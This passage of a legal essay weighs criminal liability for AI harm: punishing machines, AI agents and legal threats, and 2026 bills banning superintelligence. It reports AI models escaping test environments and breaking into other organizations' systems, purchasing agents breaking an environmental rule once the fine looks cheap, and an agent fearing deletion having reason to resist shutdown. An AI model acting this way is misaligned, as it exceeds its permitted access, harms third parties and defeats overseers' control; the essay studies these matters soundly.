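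The Responsible Person scheme has a deeper problem. If that person neglected a duty, someone was culpable and the case was not a Hard AI Crime. If the person did everything required, a conviction would condemn someone who did no wrong. Abbott and Sarch have "serious reservations" about criminal liability without fault, but without it the scheme only narrows the gap, by turning some failures of supervision into offences, and leaves the remaining cases to civil law. That may be the right outcome, but it is more modest than their claim to capture "much of the expressive benefit" of convicting the AI.

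Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez describe the same problem as a negligence dilemma. People who deploy an AI system can foresee that it may go wrong but not how, so they seem to be liable either for nothing or for everything. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez reject the first conclusion by comparing deployers to a zoo manager, who cannot let a tiger out and then plead that tigers are uncontrollable. They reject the second because strict criminal liability for everyone involved would be disproportionate, given how much society gains from AI. They suggest that states could limit criminal liability to people who fall short of the state of the art or fail to take reasonable precautions. Even then, a regulator could enforce those standards with fines and bans, so a legislature would still have to explain what convictions add. It would have to do the same for new offences aimed at the developers of dangerous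 AI.

Some governments have not rushed to legislate. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire* (2025), Belgium replies that AI systems cannot currently be criminally liable, and doubts that existing penalties would make sense for them even if they could be. It expects most intentional offences involving AI to go unpunished unless someone used or programmed the system for that purpose. Even so, it sees no current need for specific offences covering AI built for malicious purposes or the sale of prohibited systems. Bosnia and Herzegovina also does not treat AI as a subject of criminal liability and applies its general rules on intent and negligence to people. Neither reply invokes the last-resort principle. Belgium says it must evaluate the matter before deciding on reform, which could reflect restraint or a lack of urgency.

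### The wish to see the machine punished

Husak's distinction between preventing and censuring implies that the milder measures in the table don't replace punishment meant to censure the AI, because none of them condemns the AI.

Christina Mulligan gives the most direct reason for condemning the robot itself. She argues that revenge against a robot may be necessary to satisfy the people it has harmed, and that they cannot simply decide to get the same satisfaction elsewhere. On this view, punishing the developer may leave victims as dissatisfied as before. Abbott and Sarch reply that satisfying a demand for retaliation comes close to mob justice, and that popularity does not make a practice just.

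There is some evidence that people want to punish machines. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) recruited 3,315 US residents online. Each participant read about a harmful act in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. The agent was either supervised or fully autonomous. Participants rated how responsible the agent was, how far it should be punished and how aware it was of its actions, on a four-point scale that seems, from the averages, to have run from 0 to 3.

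| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish the machines even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. They wanted to punish humans much more. On a five-point scale centred on zero, they tended to doubt that punishment would give a machine its just deserts (−0.89) or deter it (−0.75), but tended to think a machine could learn from its mistakes (+0.55). A smaller, demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar results.

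Retraining may not satisfy the public, even though reform was the only purpose of punishment that survey participants thought achievable. Those who believed more strongly in reform did not have a stronger wish to punish, whereas those who believed more strongly in deterrence or retribution did. The survey also cannot confirm Mulligan's claim, because its participants were not victims. They wanted the people and companies involved with the machine punished too, and Lima and colleagues leave open whether punishing a manufacturer would reduce the wish to punish its product.

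Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's response to harm by AI leaves victims and the public dissatisfied. They ask whether people would regard deleting a program or reassigning it to other work as punishment. They also ask whether blaming the AI would let its developers escape blame, and whether companies might give products human traits for that purpose. People's considered opinions may also differ from their impulses. In an experiment the paper cites, people who found that a computer had cheated them when dividing money gave up some of their own reward to reduce the computer's, though they later recognized that money meant nothing to it.

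Even if research showed that convictions comfort victims, convicting a program that is incapable of guilt would comfort them with a falsehood, because a conviction declares that the defendant did wrong. An official inquiry could establish what happened, acknowledge the harm and identify the missing precautions without saying anything false. Husak's doubts about other rituals of condemnation support conviction only where there is someone to censure. Milder measures can therefore answer the argument from censure only if the culpability objection holds, meaning that the program is indeed incapable of guilt.

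### Agents that can read the law

The assumption that AI does not respond to legal threats has become less plausible since 2019. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can now take a regulation into account when they plan. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that competent agents will respond to liability and punishment even if they are not trained to, as long as they know of the sanction and it affects their goals. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) expresses more doubt, because agents do not by default value money or personal freedom.

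An agent whose task is to save its employer money has a reason to avoid a fine on the employer, whether or not it cares about money itself. But civil and administrative law already allow that fine without treating the agent as a defendant. For the agent to fear a penalty of its own, developers would have to make it averse to punishment. Ungless and colleagues note that this raises the problem of artificial suffering. An agent that feared deletion would also have a reason to resist being shut down.

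An experiment with AI purchasing agents similar to Random Shopper shows that threats can backfire. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve AI models act as a company's purchasing agent, with instructions to keep costs down. A regulation required the company to buy from environmentally certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. Ten of the models complied every time when told only that the law required certified vendors. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models and stayed at 100% in the other five. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%.

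The researchers compare this with a study of daycare centres in which a fine for late pickups made parents come late more often, apparently because they treated it as a price. The researchers did not threaten the agents themselves with a penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how they would react to one. But it is evidence against the assumption that adding a sanction to a rule always strengthens the rule.

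A more direct approach is to build agents that obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal that advanced agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. Abbott and Sarch had already said that programming an AI to stay within the law may work better than programming it to react to convictions. This would also help with Random Shopper, because developers who train a program to refuse illegal purchases in general don't have to foresee the particular purchase.

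The approach has limits. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that laws written for humans may permit acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that concepts such as intent do not apply straightforwardly to machines. Compliance also varied between models, from 43.5% in the worst to 89.5% in the best, across the conditions Okamoto and colleagues tested, which included pressure from managers and coworkers. A company that relies on such an agent would still need a safeguard outside it, such as a payment system that rejects uncertified vendors.

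## Does the last-resort principle count against making risky AI development a crime?

In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills that would imprison people for developing superintelligence, which roughly means AI that exceeds human abilities or could overpower human authorities. The last-resort principle applies more naturally to these bills than to direct liability, because the bills would create new crimes and the defendants would be people, who can suffer in prison and deserve blame. Hörnle also mentions the principle in connection with bans. Both bills rely on endangerment offences.

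### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

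The ban would also cover AI that is not superintelligent. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "precursor" characteristic, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate AI research and, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the capacities to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Separately, the bill would pause work on systems whose training takes 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

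Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. The Atomic Energy Act is harsher, with a minimum of 25 years for knowingly taking part in the development of an atomic weapon, though the sponsors describe 20 years as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It is also much clearer what counts as an atomic weapon than what counts as prohibited AI development.

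ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI.

### The ControlAI bill

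The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, drafted it. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support this one because it does not consider a ban the "right approach", though it is exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

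The provisions described here come from the May 2026 draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can subvert, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system that surpassed every mathematician would not meet this definition unless it also had that power. Pinsent Masons quotes an almost identical definition from the September bill, but other clauses may have changed.

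| Offence | What the person must have done | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional development | Intentionally engaged in activities designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development | Life in prison |
| Reckless development | Disregarded a substantial risk of doing so | Life in prison |
| Deployment or operation | Intentionally deployed or operated superintelligence | Life in prison |
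| Automating AI research | Intentionally pursued AI research that AI systems carry out largely on their own | Life in prison |
| Neglecting precautions | Failed, without reasonable excuse, to take the safety precautions that regulations prescribe | Fine |
| Defying the authorities | Obstructed an inspector or disobeyed an order to stop | Two years in prison |

A court could fine a company convicted of one of the first four offences up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and would have to order the destruction of the models involved.

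The draft also contains milder tools. Suppliers of computing power who break reporting rules face civil penalties. A minister can issue a suspension notice ordering a developer to stop an activity if the minister reasonably believes that the developer has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing would contribute to the risk of superintelligence. An emergency direction can do the same even if nobody has broken any rule. It lasts up to six months at a time. Before giving one, the minister must consider whether less restrictive measures would be adequate.

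That last duty is the necessity test that Tuori identifies with the last-resort principle, but the draft applies it only to the minister's orders. A prosecutor could seek a life sentence even if no one had first tried a suspension notice. Parliament itself would have to apply the test to the offences when deciding whether to create them.

### How blameworthy is the conduct?

Someone who knowingly builds a machine that can defeat the army and the police exposes everyone in the country to enormous danger without their consent. If any endangerment offence deserves a severe penalty, this one does. Schlangen objects in *Reason* that the American bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, but the law against dangerous driving does not require actual harm either.

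The problem is that the offences reach well beyond this case. Under the British draft, "facilitating" superintelligence includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. One such skill is breaking into computer systems without meaningful human direction. A security company that trains a model to do this, so that its clients can find their weaknesses before attackers do, might commit the bill's most serious offence even if it has no interest in superintelligence. The draft expressly rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial.

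The draft also stretches recklessness beyond knowing risk-taking. A person counts as reckless if they "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk and a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have gone ahead. This is close to negligence, and a life sentence is an extraordinary maximum for negligence that has hurt nobody. The court must presume that the risk was substantial if the person's activities led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. The draft does not state whether the accused can rebut this presumption, although the next subsection, on breaches of the prescribed precautions, explicitly allows contrary evidence.

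Individuals have a defence, but they must prove that they did not intend to take part in activities that might amount to an offence, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who knew that a project might amount to an offence cannot use the defence, however careful they were. This limit matters because the draft treats anyone partly responsible for another person's offence as having committed it too.

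The offence of automating AI research applies only when an AI system at least materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no human has specified or approved these before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore stay within the law by having people sign off on each stage. Skipping a sign-off breaches a safety rule, which in Jareborg's scheme is less blameworthy than endangering or harming someone. Yet the maximum penalty is the same as for deliberately building superintelligence.

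The American bill has a similar problem with conduct that is already common. Its sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and automate research, both of which are on the bill's list of forbidden characteristics. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the systems that leading laboratories are developing now. The sponsors might welcome that, since they want a pause, but an order to stop can impose a pause without treating everyone who possesses such a system as a criminal.

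### Milder measures, mostly untried

Administrative alternatives exist, but there has been little time to see whether they fail. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power only since August 2026, a month before the two bills appeared.

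In the United States, a 2025 Senate bill would set up a federal evaluation programme for advanced AI and fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, summarized on Rep. Trahan's website, would rely on a centre in the Commerce Department and on independent verifiers. Neither is law. In Britain, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* promotes giving ministers the power to order data centres to shut down.

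These measures look promising because frontier developers are few and easy to identify. Jareborg counts this against the need for a crime. Training the largest models takes vast amounts of computing power, and the British draft would make suppliers keep a register of who uses it and for what. A government with that register could send an inspector to every relevant company. The argument will weaken if training becomes cheap enough for many more people to do it.

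The corporate fine in the British draft doesn't need a criminal conviction either. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can already fine internet companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Parliament could give an AI regulator the same power. A conviction adds censure, the prison sentence for individuals and, in the American bill, the dissolution of the company.

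Prison may well deter companies where fines would not. A company that expects to dominate the world economy might accept a fine of 10% of its turnover as a business cost. Shareholders would bear most of that fine, but a chief executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to them. Criminal liability also reaches employees, whose cooperation a company needs. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Others who share their worries but keep doing the work might refuse if it were a crime.

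By Husak's reasoning, adding criminal law to licensing and fines will probably prevent more harm. The Sanders and Casar bill combines them: it would license advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Whether the extra prevention justifies the criminal offences depends on how well the milder measures work, and there is little evidence on that so far.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

The American sponsors offer evidence that existing controls have failed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI models had left test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and accessed four other services, while Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organizations. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office states in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce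 Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its breach. The office adds that all three companies had promised to pause or stop development if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

The incidents are good evidence that self-regulation isn't enough, because companies with strong commercial reasons to avoid embarrassment could not reliably contain their own products. But self-regulation is the mildest measure. No federal licensing authority had approved the tests, no inspector had checked the containment, and the European Commission could not yet impose fines when OpenAI made its disclosure in late July. The incidents therefore can't show that licensing, inspection or heavy administrative fines would have failed.

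They also make a better case for a different crime, recklessly failing to contain an AI system under test. Hacking offences generally require intent, so they may not cover a company whose model broke into a computer system that nobody told it to attack. A legislature could close that gap with the new offence, which would apply whether or not the AI system was close to superintelligence. Even then, the legislature should ask whether a regulator could enforce containment standards without the new offence.

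### Irreversible harm

Supporters of a ban can reply that legislators should not wait to see whether milder measures work, because if superintelligence escaped human control, they might not get another chance to pass a stricter law. German judges reasoned similarly in 1975, and even Jareborg does not ask legislators to try everything else first.

This argument is strong against a policy of waiting, but it supports any early intervention, not criminal law in particular. A licensing authority also acts before the harm occurs. Punishment mostly comes afterwards, and if the worst happened, there might be no court left to impose it. The threat of prison can still prevent a catastrophe by deterring people, but a developer who believes the system is safe will not expect to be punished for causing one.

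The British draft deals with this by punishing earlier steps: improving a dangerous skill, automating research, or neglecting a precaution. Such offences can stop a project in time. They also illustrate Tuori's worry that precaution has no natural stopping point, because each step towards superintelligence is made easier by an earlier one. The minister could also extend the offences by adding more skills and research goals to the lists by regulation.

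The state's duty to protect its citizens doesn't settle the matter, because the 1975 court made that duty depend on other means being inadequate, which is the point in dispute. Jareborg's exception for the gravest wrongs might cover deliberately creating a machine that can overthrow the government, but it clearly does not cover failing to consider whether a new training method could contribute to such a machine.

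### Proof, relocation and silence

A ban on superintelligence raises unusual problems of proof. A prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that a company risked creating a system whose powers might become clear only once it existed. The presumption of substantial risk lets the prosecutor prove an improvement in some skill instead, which is easier. But a conviction that relies on this presumption establishes less about the danger that justified the offence.

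Developers might also move abroad. The British offences apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, so a company could train its models elsewhere. For this reason, both bills would have their governments pursue an international agreement. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. But relocation is a problem for any national restriction, including a strict licensing system, so it counts more against a country acting alone than against using criminal law.

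Fear of prosecution could also discourage companies from disclosing incidents, a problem more specific to criminal law. The public knows about the incidents of 2026 largely because the companies disclosed them. Under the British draft, a company that reported a similar incident could give prosecutors evidence that it had improved its model's ability to break into computers, which would trigger the presumption of substantial risk. Its managers would have to weigh the public's need to know against a possible life sentence.

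ControlAI anticipated this problem in its draft, which requires the minister to create a self-reporting scheme so that fear of being charged does not deter people from reporting accidents. The draft would also give whistle-blowers secure channels and immunity if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches. But the self-reporting scheme would protect only those who can show that they took prescribed precautions. Careless developers, whose accidents a regulator most needs to hear about, would still have a reason to keep quiet. The offences could also apply for up to three months before the scheme exists, because they would take effect three months after the bill became law, while the minister would have six months to create the scheme.

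### A narrower crime

A legislature could keep the threat of prison and still give milder measures priority. It could limit the most serious offence to people who knowingly and intentionally develop superintelligence. For everything else, including automated research and dangerous skills, it could require a licence or let a regulator order a halt, and punish only those who proceed without the licence or defy the order.

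This would answer several of the objections. A person who defies a specific order knows what the law forbids, so a vague definition does less harm and blame is easier to establish. The security company in the earlier example would get a warning before any prosecution, and a laboratory could report an accident without confessing to a crime. The British draft already provides most of the powers this would need, through its suspension notices and emergency directions.

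The weakness of this design is that it depends on the regulator noticing in time. A developer who works in secret never receives an order and can't be punished for defying one, so concealment itself would need a penalty that a determined developer would take seriously. ControlAI's draft sets a maximum of two years for deliberately hiding information from the authorities.
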